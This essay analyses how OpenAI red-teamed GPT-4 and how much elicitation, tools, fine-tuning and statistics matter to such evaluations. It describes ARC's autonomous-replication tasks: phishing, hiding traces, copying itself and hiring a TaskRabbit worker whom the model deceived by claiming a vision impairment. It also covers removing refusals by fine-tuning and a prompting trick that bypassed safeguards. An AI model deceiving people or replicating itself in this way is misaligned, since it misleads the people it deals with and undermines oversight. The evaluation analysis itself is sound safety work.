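| Better prompts | Labenz used them and shared them, but recalled few others using advanced techniques |
| Worked examples | OpenAI described its printed examples as "not zero-shot", which usually means the prompts contained examples, but gave no details |
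| Repeated attempts | ARC had the model generate several options and a person choose the best |
| Tools | ARC and at least one chemistry tester used them |
| Scaffolding | ARC and the same chemistry tester used it |
| Fine-tuning for the task | None reported, and OpenAI did not let ARC do it |

### "No improvement over GPT-3"

Labenz did not believe the tester who reported "No improvement over GPT-3", and concluded that the tester must be using the model badly. In the account that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, he explained that in mid-2022 people had to engineer their prompts to get the best out of a language model, whereas by late 2023 they could often just ask.

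Giving GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same clumsy prompt can hide the difference between them. GPT-3 might answer badly because it lacks the knowledge, and GPT-4 because the prompt didn't make clear what the tester wanted. The tester would then see two bad answers and honestly report no improvement. A question that is far too easy or hard for both models has the same effect.

Later experiments on GPT-4 agents (models connected to software that lets them act) showed that performance depends heavily on the set-up. METR (2024) compared its own very simple agent program with two based on the open-source projects AutoGPT and LangChain, and found that the other two performed noticeably worse with the same model. It concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make performance worse by accident. Someone who had tried only the weaker programs would have underestimated GPT-4.

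Labenz's earlier interview complicates his criticism of the other testers. Two weeks after the launch, he told The Cognitive Revolution that most of his successes had needed no tinkering with the prompt, only a couple of sentences telling the model that it was a doctor or an immigration attorney. Either the other testers lacked a fairly basic skill, or their tasks were harder to set up than his imaginary consultations.

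The sceptical tester may also have been right, if their subject was cybersecurity. OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4's cybersecurity capabilities were "not vastly superior to previous generations" of language models, though that conclusion may have relied partly on reports like this one. Labenz did not name the tester's subject, but if the prompts he posted in reply worked as well as he said, at least some of these reports mainly reflected how the testers had prompted the model.

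### ARC's test of autonomous replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put much more work into drawing out GPT-4's abilities. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran in a loop. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and a command, and the program ran the command and returned the result. The model could also delegate part of the job to another copy of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

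ARC split this into smaller tasks. The model had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, and hide its traces on its current server. It also had to hire people online for simple jobs and make sensible high-level plans, including identifying the main weaknesses in its own situation.

Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, described the method to Asterisk. The team gave the model a task and watched how it failed. If they thought it could have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, for example with a different tool, they tried to supply the tool and ran the task again. ARC had no good way to connect the model to the web at the time, so a person acted as its browser. Sometimes a person also chose the most promising of several outputs, or corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether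 the model would succeed without it. Barnes called some of these methods "hacks". ARC could not fine-tune the model, so it tried to identify the problems that fine-tuning would remove and fix them by hand.

The testers gave GPT-4 a lot of help in the best-known run. According to METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, they instructed the model in its prompt to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account.

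When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the worker, who asked whether it was a robot, and it came up with the excuse of a vision impairment without any hint. The worker solved the last puzzle, but it had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run. OpenAI left both the hint and the expired puzzle out of its summary in the system card.

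The researcher's help makes this weaker evidence that the capability exists, because a person supplied a step that the model had missed. The same kind of help strengthens ARC's null finding, because a model that can't replicate itself even when people browse for it, choose among its outputs and correct its mistakes is less likely to manage it alone. Barnes also said that her team had not found ways to improve models' performance very much on these tasks. On phishing, for instance, GPT-4 knew the steps but sent the email before building the website it linked to.

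OpenAI named two conditions for a reliable judgement of GPT-4-launch, a test of the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself, and neither was met. Correcting mistakes by hand is an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning because the researchers have to guess which mistakes training would remove. They underestimate the model if they correct too few and credit it with their own abilities if they correct too many. ARC's team later changed its approach, and in the report by Kinniment and colleagues, people intervened only to get past refusals, not to help an agent that was stuck.

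### The chemist's tools

The chemistry tester also gave GPT-4 tools, but needed far less help from other people during the run. The system card's example starts from the harmless leukaemia drug mentioned earlier. The tester connected GPT-4-early to programs that could search and summarise scientific papers, look up a molecule's structure, search for patents, suggest small changes to a compound and check whether a supplier sold it. The prompt described each tool in a line and set out a repeating cycle of writing down a thought, choosing a tool, giving it an input and reading the result. It also included an instruction not to guess at chemical structures.

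In the printed run, the model found a compound that acts on the same target in the body as the drug, then sent the compound's name to the program that suggests changes. The program rejected the name with an error message showing that it needed the structure in a standard notation, so the model looked that up. Without the tools, the model would have had to write out the structure from memory, and a mistake there could have spoiled everything that followed.

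In most of the weapons testing that OpenAI described, testers put questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. OpenAI did not say whether the testers who failed to get new biochemical substances from GPT-4 had connected it to any tools, so their result may apply only to GPT-4 without tools.

Few of the other experts could have copied the chemistry tester's set-up, because it required skill in both programming and chemistry. OpenAI described it as one example of red teamers evaluating GPT-4 with tools, so others may have done similar work. OpenAI did not report how many did, or how their results compared with those of testers who only typed questions.

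### How much elicitation can add

By the end of 2023, researchers had published results for dozens of ways to improve a trained model, but they had used different tests, which made the results hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted some of these results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lets a model trained with an amount of computing C match the score of a model trained with an amount C′ without the technique, the gain is C′ divided by C.

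Toolformer, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting was worth more than a ninefold increase on many tests. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase.

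These gains were also cheap, as fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1 per cent would be about $500,000, excluding staff costs.

The figures probably make elicitation look more powerful than it usually is. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, and researchers tend to publish techniques with tests on which they work well. A gain on one test may also not carry over to others. For example, training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in computing would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues said they didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates were informative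 taken together.

In March 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's further training had improved GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy tasks that included fixing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions. The base model succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with a simple agent program and a few worked examples in the prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time with the same program. That increase was about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when both used METR's best agent program.

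METR then tried to improve the agent by adding tools for browsing and editing files, refining the prompts, and having it generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatically improving a model that its developer has already trained well isn't easy, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

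METR's results are an imperfect guide to the 2022 campaign. The tasks were not chosen to measure dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's training may have improved performance on everyday computer work much more than on weapons chemistry. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the model's score of 5 per cent may be too low. The experts mostly used versions that already followed instructions, so their starting point would have been above 5 per cent.

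The results suggest that the first steps of elicitation help the most. ARC had already taken several of them, so more prompting and better tools might not have changed its result much. A tester who stopped after a few plain questions had much more to gain from a few more hours of work.

### Training a model for the worst case

OpenAI did far more elicitation in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and fine-tune such models, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That budget is at least five times the upper estimate of what OpenAI paid all the outside experts who tested GPT-4 combined.

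They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, with access to a computer terminal.

Fine-tuning changed the biology results a great deal. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals and some from greater ability. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

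Fine-tuning for cybersecurity made almost no difference. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On harder exercises that imitate a real network, every model tested scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. These problems had little to do with security, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in this kind of general skill. The researchers also tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points.

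The biology result shows that refusals can hide much of what a model can do, but most of the GPT-4 experts had access to a version that rarely refused, so they would have avoided the largest part of this problem. The cybersecurity result suggests that fine-tuning might not have fixed GPT-4's poor performance at building exploits. But gpt-oss had been trained much more for multi-step work than GPT-4-early, so there may have been less left for fine-tuning to add.

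According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The group was judging a model that its own company wanted to release, though SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped with some of the tests. Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small, their scaffolding was basic, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

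Other developers have adopted similar tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities for its Inkling models, alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing the worst case for open-weight models. It also says that rigorously estimating that worst case is an unsolved problem, so even a test like OpenAI's in 2025 doesn't establish the most a model can do.

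### Did prompting match the real threat?

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, and customers could not fine-tune the model at launch. A defender of the campaign could therefore argue that prompting was the right test, because it was all a criminal could do. OpenAI's later practice gives this argument some support. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning when they estimated the most an attacker could get from o3, whose weights OpenAI also kept private. They used a version trained to help with any request, which was a similar kind of model to GPT-4-early.

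This is a fair defence of the missing fine-tuning, at least for the first weeks after launch, but not of weak prompting, because the public could also use worked examples, repeated attempts, tools and scaffolding. An attacker with a developer account could have built the chemistry tester's loop without OpenAI's help. Under this defence, the testing should therefore be judged against the most a skilled user could do without fine-tuning, and only ARC and a few individuals seem to have come close to that.

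Even the part about fine-tuning holds only while OpenAI controls the weights and keeps fine-tuning closed. METR recommended leaving a safety margin for improvements that outsiders might make, particularly if someone stole the weights. A thief could fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then train it for a particular purpose, at a small fraction of what OpenAI spent on the original training. The risk of theft may have been low, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn a stolen copy.

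OpenAI also made fine-tuning available. By March 2024, METR had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model that rated its GPT-4 agent's actions, so the conditions of March 2023 lasted less than a year. This doesn't show that anybody could have trained GPT-4 for harm, because the service allowed only one kind of training and METR had OpenAI's support. But a safety assessment that assumes customers can't fine-tune a model needs repeating before the developer lets them do it.

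Meanwhile, users were getting better at elicitation. Soon after the launch, a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that lets the model split a large goal into smaller tasks and work through them. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC's evaluation team acknowledged that the developer said the system card's description of their test had inspired him. They thought someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway. The August 2023 version of Auto-GPT was one of the two programs that did worse than METR's simple agent, so the public did not overtake ARC's team at once. But the other experts had mostly tested the model without any such program, and within months anyone with access to GPT-4 could download one.

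Davidson and colleagues suggested dealing with such changes through a safety buffer, where developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Barnes told Asterisk that auditors should get the base model and a fixed budget for improving it, then judge the improved version. She admitted that this becomes difficult when tools develop quickly, because a model's abilities might be very different a year later even if its developer did nothing. Even so, if the GPT-4 system card had stated a budget, readers would have known how much effort testers made before the card reported that the model "could not" do something.

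## What can examples show without baselines or statistics?

A transcript can prove that GPT-4 once answered a question about weapons. Testers need a baseline to tell whether the answer was better than what people could have found without the model, and they need counts to tell how often GPT-4 would give it. OpenAI reported very few baselines or counts, although several claims in the system card depend on them.

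### Hours saved against a search engine

The closest thing to a baseline in the card is a comparison with traditional search engines. The weapons testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and the search engines. OpenAI reported that the testers finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by "several hours", without losing accuracy. It concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts can understand.

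OpenAI did not report how many testers took part, how many questions they asked, which tool they used first, who judged the answers, or how much the time savings varied. Any of these could have produced the reported saving or hidden a larger one.

The order in which a tester uses two tools can distort the comparison between them. If a tester finds an answer in six hours with a search engine and then gets it from GPT-4 in two, some of the four-hour difference may come from already knowing the right technical terms and being able to recognise the answer. If the tester uses GPT-4 first, the same knowledge speeds up the later search, and the model may look useless. Having half the testers start with each tool would balance out this effect.

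The testers also picked the questions. GPT-4 was likely to do well on explanations scattered across many textbooks and badly on anything recent, so the time saved depended on which questions they asked. They presumably also decided when their research was complete. OpenAI warned that GPT-4's inaccurate answers about weapons often appeared persuasive, and a tester who stopped at a persuasive answer would have saved time that should have been spent checking it. A very careful tester might have checked every sentence and saved little or no time, even where a less careful user would have saved some.

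"In some cases" describes only the best results. If GPT-4 saved five hours on two questions out of ten and nothing on the other eight, the average saving would be one hour. The conclusion about non-experts goes further beyond the evidence, because OpenAI recruited its testers for their expertise. Novices might save more time than specialists, who already know where to look, or they might follow a wrong answer that a specialist would have rejected.

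Gaulkin reported that there was no rigorous speed comparison, which is compatible with OpenAI's account if the testers timed themselves informally. Lauren Kahn was looking for anything that made GPT-4 much more dangerous than "say, Google", and found the procedural detail of its answers only "a little bit novel". John Burden, the Cambridge evaluation researcher, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons, but he said the cut in research time was perhaps the more worrying part. The time saved would therefore have been worth measuring properly.

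OpenAI made other comparisons with even less detail. It wrote that GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor, but did not say which propagandists or who judged the comparison. It also wrote that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance or for exploiting vulnerabilities, without naming the tools. Readers can't check either the claim that makes the model sound more dangerous or the one that makes it sound less so.

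### Standards for reporting a baseline

After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting this kind of information about chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it for benchmarks but noted that many of the same considerations apply to red teaming. The checklist shows how little OpenAI reported about the search-engine comparison, though it would be unfair to fault a 2023 document for missing a 2025 standard.

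| Detail that McCaslin and colleagues ask for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Number of test items | "A set of questions" |
| Exact model version | "GPT-4" |
| Who provided the human baseline, and how the testers recruited them | Red teamers, number not given |
| Human performance statistics | "Several hours" saved "in some cases" |
| How the testers drew out people's best performance | Nothing |
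| Measures of uncertainty | Nothing |

If a human baseline is inappropriate or impractical, McCaslin and colleagues ask the developer to explain why and offer another comparison. This exception matters for weapons research because some tasks are too dangerous to give to a group of volunteers. Even under this exception, OpenAI would still have needed to count the questions.

Developers still omit such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this checklist and found that all three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers the work before a test, including an analysis plan, a pilot and calibrated baselines. Without a plan, testers can decide afterwards which questions count, and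 so find a saving in almost any results.

OpenAI ran one careful comparison for the GPT-4 launch, but it concerned customer satisfaction. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and sampled one response to each from GPT-4-launch and one from a version of GPT-3.5. It showed people the two responses in random order and had them choose the better one without knowing which model had written it. They preferred GPT-4-launch on 70.2 per cent of prompts, and with so many prompts the margin of sampling error is about one percentage point. Judging weapons research is slower and needs specialists, so OpenAI could not have repeated this on the same scale. Randomising the order and hiding the source of the answers from the judges would still have taken very little extra work.

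### Cherry-picked pairs

OpenAI wrote that no single one of its cherry-picked examples can show the breadth of ways a problem may appear. Many of the examples pair a harmful answer from GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch's response to the same prompt, usually a refusal. Because OpenAI chose these prompts for having led to harmful content in the early version, a later version would look better on them even if nothing had changed.

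If two identical models each give a harmful answer half the time, at random, then 100 prompts that drew a harmful answer from the first will draw about 50 from the second. The second model will seem to have halved the number of harmful answers, although it is the same as the first. OpenAI's training did change GPT-4, but the printed pairs can't show by how much. Not all the pairs are flattering to the released version, which still wrote a hostile sentence about Jews in one of them.

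### "Do not execute benchmarks"

Benchmarks would have given testers quantitative results, but OpenAI banned testers from running them. In the account that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, Labenz said he had always found the ban odd. People normally run a benchmark with a script that submits hundreds or thousands of questions and averages the scores. Labenz worked by hand, so he could compare GPT-4 only roughly with published results for other models.

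If GPT-4 answered 14 of 20 questions correctly, it would score 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 86 per cent. Twenty questions are enough to detect a large improvement over GPT-3, but too few to detect a slight improvement from one checkpoint to the next.

Labenz reported no reason for the rule. OpenAI may have worried that leaked scores would reveal how good its unreleased model was, and it may have thought specialists' time was too valuable for questions its own staff could run overnight. Both reasons would be sensible, and general-knowledge benchmarks would have revealed little about weapons. But a toxicologist could have written and scored 50 questions about toxicology. If testers thought the rule forbade this too, OpenAI lost some of the most useful numbers the campaign could have produced.

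### What a hundred failures leave open

Counting would also have made the null findings easier to interpret. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n. This is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval, or the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n failures.

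For example, 100 failures and no successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Ten failures and no successes would be consistent with a rate as high as about 26 per cent (the 3/n shortcut is less accurate for small numbers). To lower the limit to one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

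This calculation requires attempts that are independent and representative of the attempts that matter, and hand-picked prompts are neither. A tester who fails usually rewords the prompt and tries again, so if the basic idea is wrong, most of the attempts will fail for the same reason. If 100 attempts consist of five ideas in 20 wordings each, it may be fairer to count them as five attempts. Five failures would be consistent with up to about 45 per cent of an attacker's possible ideas working.

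Experts' prompts may succeed more often than an ordinary user's because experts know what to ask, but less often than those of an attacker who has spent months learning how to handle the model. The model also changed during the campaign, so attempts from different months may belong to different samples. OpenAI did not report the number of attempts either. Its statement that testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances could describe five attempts or 500, so it can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the success rate.

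### Rare answers and large numbers of users

A success rate far below 3 per cent can still matter once millions of people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, pointed out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. A harmful answer may therefore appear only after release.

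They first send the same prompt many times and record the share of answers that are harmful, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, if people send 10,000 prompts that each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent.

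In practice, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This result is useful, but it holds only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones. They simulated attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledged that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the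 model. Most of their experiments also tracked the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because judging whole answers takes much more computation.

OpenAI could not have used this forecasting method in 2022, but its testers could have done the first step. A short script could have sent an important prompt 100 times and counted how often GPT-4 produced a certain kind of text. A specialist would still have had to decide whether that text was useful.

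### How many people a trial needs

A more direct way to measure uplift is to give one group the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Researchers later ran controlled trials of this kind. Such trials need many participants, which helps explain why OpenAI's testers did not run one during their red teaming.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 5 per cent of people can complete a difficult task with a search engine and 15 per cent can with the model. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power) at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard approximation for the size of each group is:

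n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

A trial with a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent would need about 140 people per group, or 280 in total. About seven people would be expected to succeed in one group and 21 in the other. If OpenAI had split 50 experts into two groups of 25, the expected successes would have been about one and four, a gap that luck could easily produce or erase. For a trial that small to have the same chance of detecting an effect, the model would have had to raise the success rate from 5 to roughly 35 per cent. A trial with 50 people would therefore probably miss a tripling of the number of people who can do something dangerous, an increase that would matter a great deal.

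Time is easier to measure than success, because every participant contributes a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose that research takes an average of six hours with a search engine and four with GPT-4, and that the time saved has a standard deviation of three hours across participants. If each person researches one question with each tool, about 20 people would be enough for 80 per cent power. They would need 200 hours in total, more than the upper estimate of 150 hours for an average field in the GPT-4 campaign, and at $100 an hour they would have cost OpenAI $20,000. So OpenAI could have afforded to test its "several hours" claim properly, but it would have had to recruit more people or give up most of the open-ended work in that field.

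### What the 82 per cent figure counts

The automated evaluations did produce numbers, but the best known, an 82 per cent drop in responses to disallowed requests, measures refusals rather than ability.

The rubrics OpenAI used in training had categories that included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, and a safe non-refusal. None of them took into account whether disallowed content was correct. A working recipe for a poison and a nonsensical one would both count as disallowed content, although only the first shows a dangerous capability. The evaluations behind OpenAI's safety figures also checked only whether responses contained disallowed content, not whether it would work.

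GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, but it was also better at reasoning and coding. An attacker who got past its refusals may therefore have been able to do more with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

The 82 per cent fall in responses to disallowed requests is also a relative figure. A drop from 50 to 9 per cent and a drop from 5 to 0.9 per cent are both falls of 82 per cent. OpenAI plotted the rates on a chart, but a reader can't work out from the headline number alone how often the released model still answered such requests. A comparable figure for weapons capability would have needed specialists to mark the answers. The expert campaign had the specialists, but OpenAI reported no counts from their work.

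### The case for open-ended probing

OpenAI's best defence is that nobody can measure a risk before knowing it exists. Ahmad and colleagues argued that outside testers are most useful where reliable benchmarks don't exist yet and where developers lack the experience to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. An expert who sees a strange answer can depart from the test plan to investigate that answer.

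Red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying, without being asked to. Their examples were enough to show that the problem was real, without a trial or confidence interval. A developer would have been unlikely to write a test for this behavior before hearing it. OpenAI later used the red teamers' data to build safeguards and evaluations that detect when the model's voice departs from the approved one.

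Testers at Microsoft defend red teaming on similar grounds. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they write that it is meant to go beyond safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems. They also acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works.

Statistics gathered too early can also mislead. If OpenAI had used its experts' time for a trial of 280 people answering a single biology question, it would have had one reliable result, perhaps about the wrong question, and would have been less likely to learn that a chemist could connect GPT-4 to a set of tools. Starting with open-ended probing was the right choice because GPT-4 was so unfamiliar in August 2022.

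Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red teaming exercises, including OpenAI's for GPT-4, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Their findings partly support this defence. Crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to keep returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, while specialists explored risks in more detail. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red teaming can be valuable, and used the term "security theater" only for treating it as a catch-all answer to every worry about a model's safety. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same point more mildly, describing red teaming as only a small part of a fuller set of tools.

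Feffer and colleagues also proposed questions for organisers to answer, including what would count as success, what they will compare the results with, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. For the weapons testing, OpenAI answered only the question about comparison, by naming search engines. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from one of the other exercises, which other researchers could count and reuse. OpenAI could have published the totals from its weapons testing without releasing the prompts, which nobody should publish.

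The defence covers what the experts discovered, but not the claims about speed, frequency and comparative skill that OpenAI added in the GPT-4 system card. It also weakens as a field matures. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking testers where a model changes the risk in terms of speed, accuracy, cost or the expertise required, which means comparing it with something else. In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI described expert red teaming as a way to discover new risks, which it then turned into "structured measurements". For GPT-4, it made such measurements for refusals and encoded text, but reported none of how much the model helped with weapons.

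## Who decided what was reported?

OpenAI chose the testers, collected their reports, decided which problems to fix and wrote the public summary while preparing to sell the model. The summary may still be accurate, but checking it requires evidence that didn't come through OpenAI, and there is little of it.

### From a tester's report to the public

The table follows a finding from the choice of tester to the published system card.

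| Stage | What OpenAI did | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing testers | Invited specialists in 13 fields | The fields and 41 names, but not everyone's hours or model versions |
| Collecting findings | Received testers' reports and examples | Only what individual testers have since described |
| Changing the model | Used findings in training and in choosing automated tests | How the released model behaved, but not how earlier versions did |
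| Writing the card | Selected examples and summarised the rest | Whether the card agrees with testers who have spoken publicly |

Changes to the model were the easiest part to check, because anyone with access to GPT-4 in 2023 could see whether it refused a request. But without the early versions, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed a fault or the fault had never been there. Murgia wrote that the testers' alarming findings had allowed OpenAI to "ensure" that such results would not appear in the public release. The card is safer to quote, because OpenAI claimed less there, saying that it had reduced risk in many areas and that "many risks still remain".

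The TaskRabbit run is an exception because ARC's evaluation team published its own account of it. That account includes the researcher's hint and the expired puzzle, which make the result look much less impressive. OpenAI had left out both, perhaps only to keep its five-line summary short. No tester has published a comparable account of the weapons work, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's summary of it has similar gaps.

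### Prompts, logs and confidentiality

OpenAI published a selection of prompts and answers in the card, with some of the longer answers in an appendix. It does not appear to have released any tester's full report or conversation logs.

The only example in the weapons section is a GPT-4-launch response about where to find some published genetic data. OpenAI introduced it as information that was already online and not specific enough to recreate a dangerous substance. It therefore illustrates none of the section's worrying findings, such as the model's feedback on plans for acquiring materials.

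Gaulkin tried to find out more in the two weeks after the launch. None of the testers he contacted gave details of specific tests, and the OpenAI researchers who had run the weapons testing were not available for comment. Other specialists had little information besides the card. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a US research institute, told him that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials. Lim may well have been right, but spoke two weeks before Andrew White's claim about a chemical weapon appeared in the press.

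The testers' confidentiality terms are not public. In the account that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, Nathan Labenz recalled OpenAI staff telling him that testers were there to test and that everything else was "total lockdown". When OpenAI advertised its Red Teaming Network later in 2023, it warned applicants that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements or could stay confidential indefinitely. The GPT-4 testers probably worked under similar terms, at least until the launch. More than a dozen of them spoke to Murgia a month after the launch, so either the terms allowed this by then or OpenAI chose not to enforce them.

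In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size, hardware, training data and training method because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI gave these reasons for withholding technical details, not the red team's results, but they are grounds for not assuming that every omission from the system card was meant to protect the public.

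### White's compound and the leukaemia drug

White told Murgia that GPT-4 had proposed a potential chemical weapon at his request and then used outside sources of information to find somewhere to have it made. In the card's weapons section, OpenAI wrote that testers "could not successfully compel the model to engineer new biochemical substances". The card's demonstration of the chemistry tools started from a harmless leukaemia drug. OpenAI did not name the tester, but it was probably White, because he described a very similar set-up.

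A reader who sees both accounts could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI left out its most alarming chemistry result. There are several more innocent explanations.

One explanation is that the null finding applied only to GPT-4 working alone, while White had connected it to tools. In the leukaemia demonstration, a separate program proposed the changes to the molecule, so OpenAI could truthfully have said that the language model engineered nothing. This distinction matters to someone studying the model, but an attacker would care only about what the whole set-up produced.

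The wording is also ambiguous. Suggesting a compound is easier than engineering one, and OpenAI may have used "biochemical" mainly for biological work, which would exclude a nerve agent. "New" is vague too. Under the prompt in the leukaemia demonstration, a compound counted as novel if nobody had patented it, whereas Murgia's description of White's compound as "an entirely new nerve agent" implies much more originality. That phrase is hers, and the claim she attributes directly to White is more modest.

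White may also have used a different version of the model from the testers who failed. GPT-4-early would have refused less than a later version with safeguards, and the word "compel" could describe a struggle with refusals. Or perhaps OpenAI's specialists decided that White's compound wouldn't work or was too close to a known agent to count as new. Murgia did not report that anyone had made or tested it.

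The tools are the most likely explanation, because both accounts mention them and this explanation doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. But the public record is not enough to rule out the other explanations. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to say when White ran the test, which version and tools he used, and whether another specialist judged the compound to be new and plausible. It could do so without identifying the compound.

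OpenAI disclosed the general danger of combining GPT-4 with other tools. It warned about this in the weapons section and referred readers to the section on interactions with other systems, which contains the leukaemia demonstration, but it didn't say that the demonstration might limit the null finding. Gaulkin, who had read the card but wrote before White's interview appeared, said the tools had enabled a tester "to generate new chemical compounds".

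A footnote to the same demonstration includes details that a company trying to bury bad news would probably have left out. When the tester tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI said it didn't know whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher, made a mistake with the package or had some other reason. It concluded that there was "some friction" in buying such chemicals and that someone would need to investigate other suppliers and countries.

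### Labenz's removal

By the autumn of 2022, Labenz had found that a basic prompting trick could bypass the safeguards in the version that had them. He asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had to meet any conditions before release and how they planned to control its successors. They said they had a plan but couldn't share it. He replied that he felt he had to tell someone outside the team, and by his account they neither encouraged nor forbade him.

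Labenz consulted a few well-connected friends, who advised him to approach the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Labenz urged them to try the model and to look into whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up with GPT-4's abilities.

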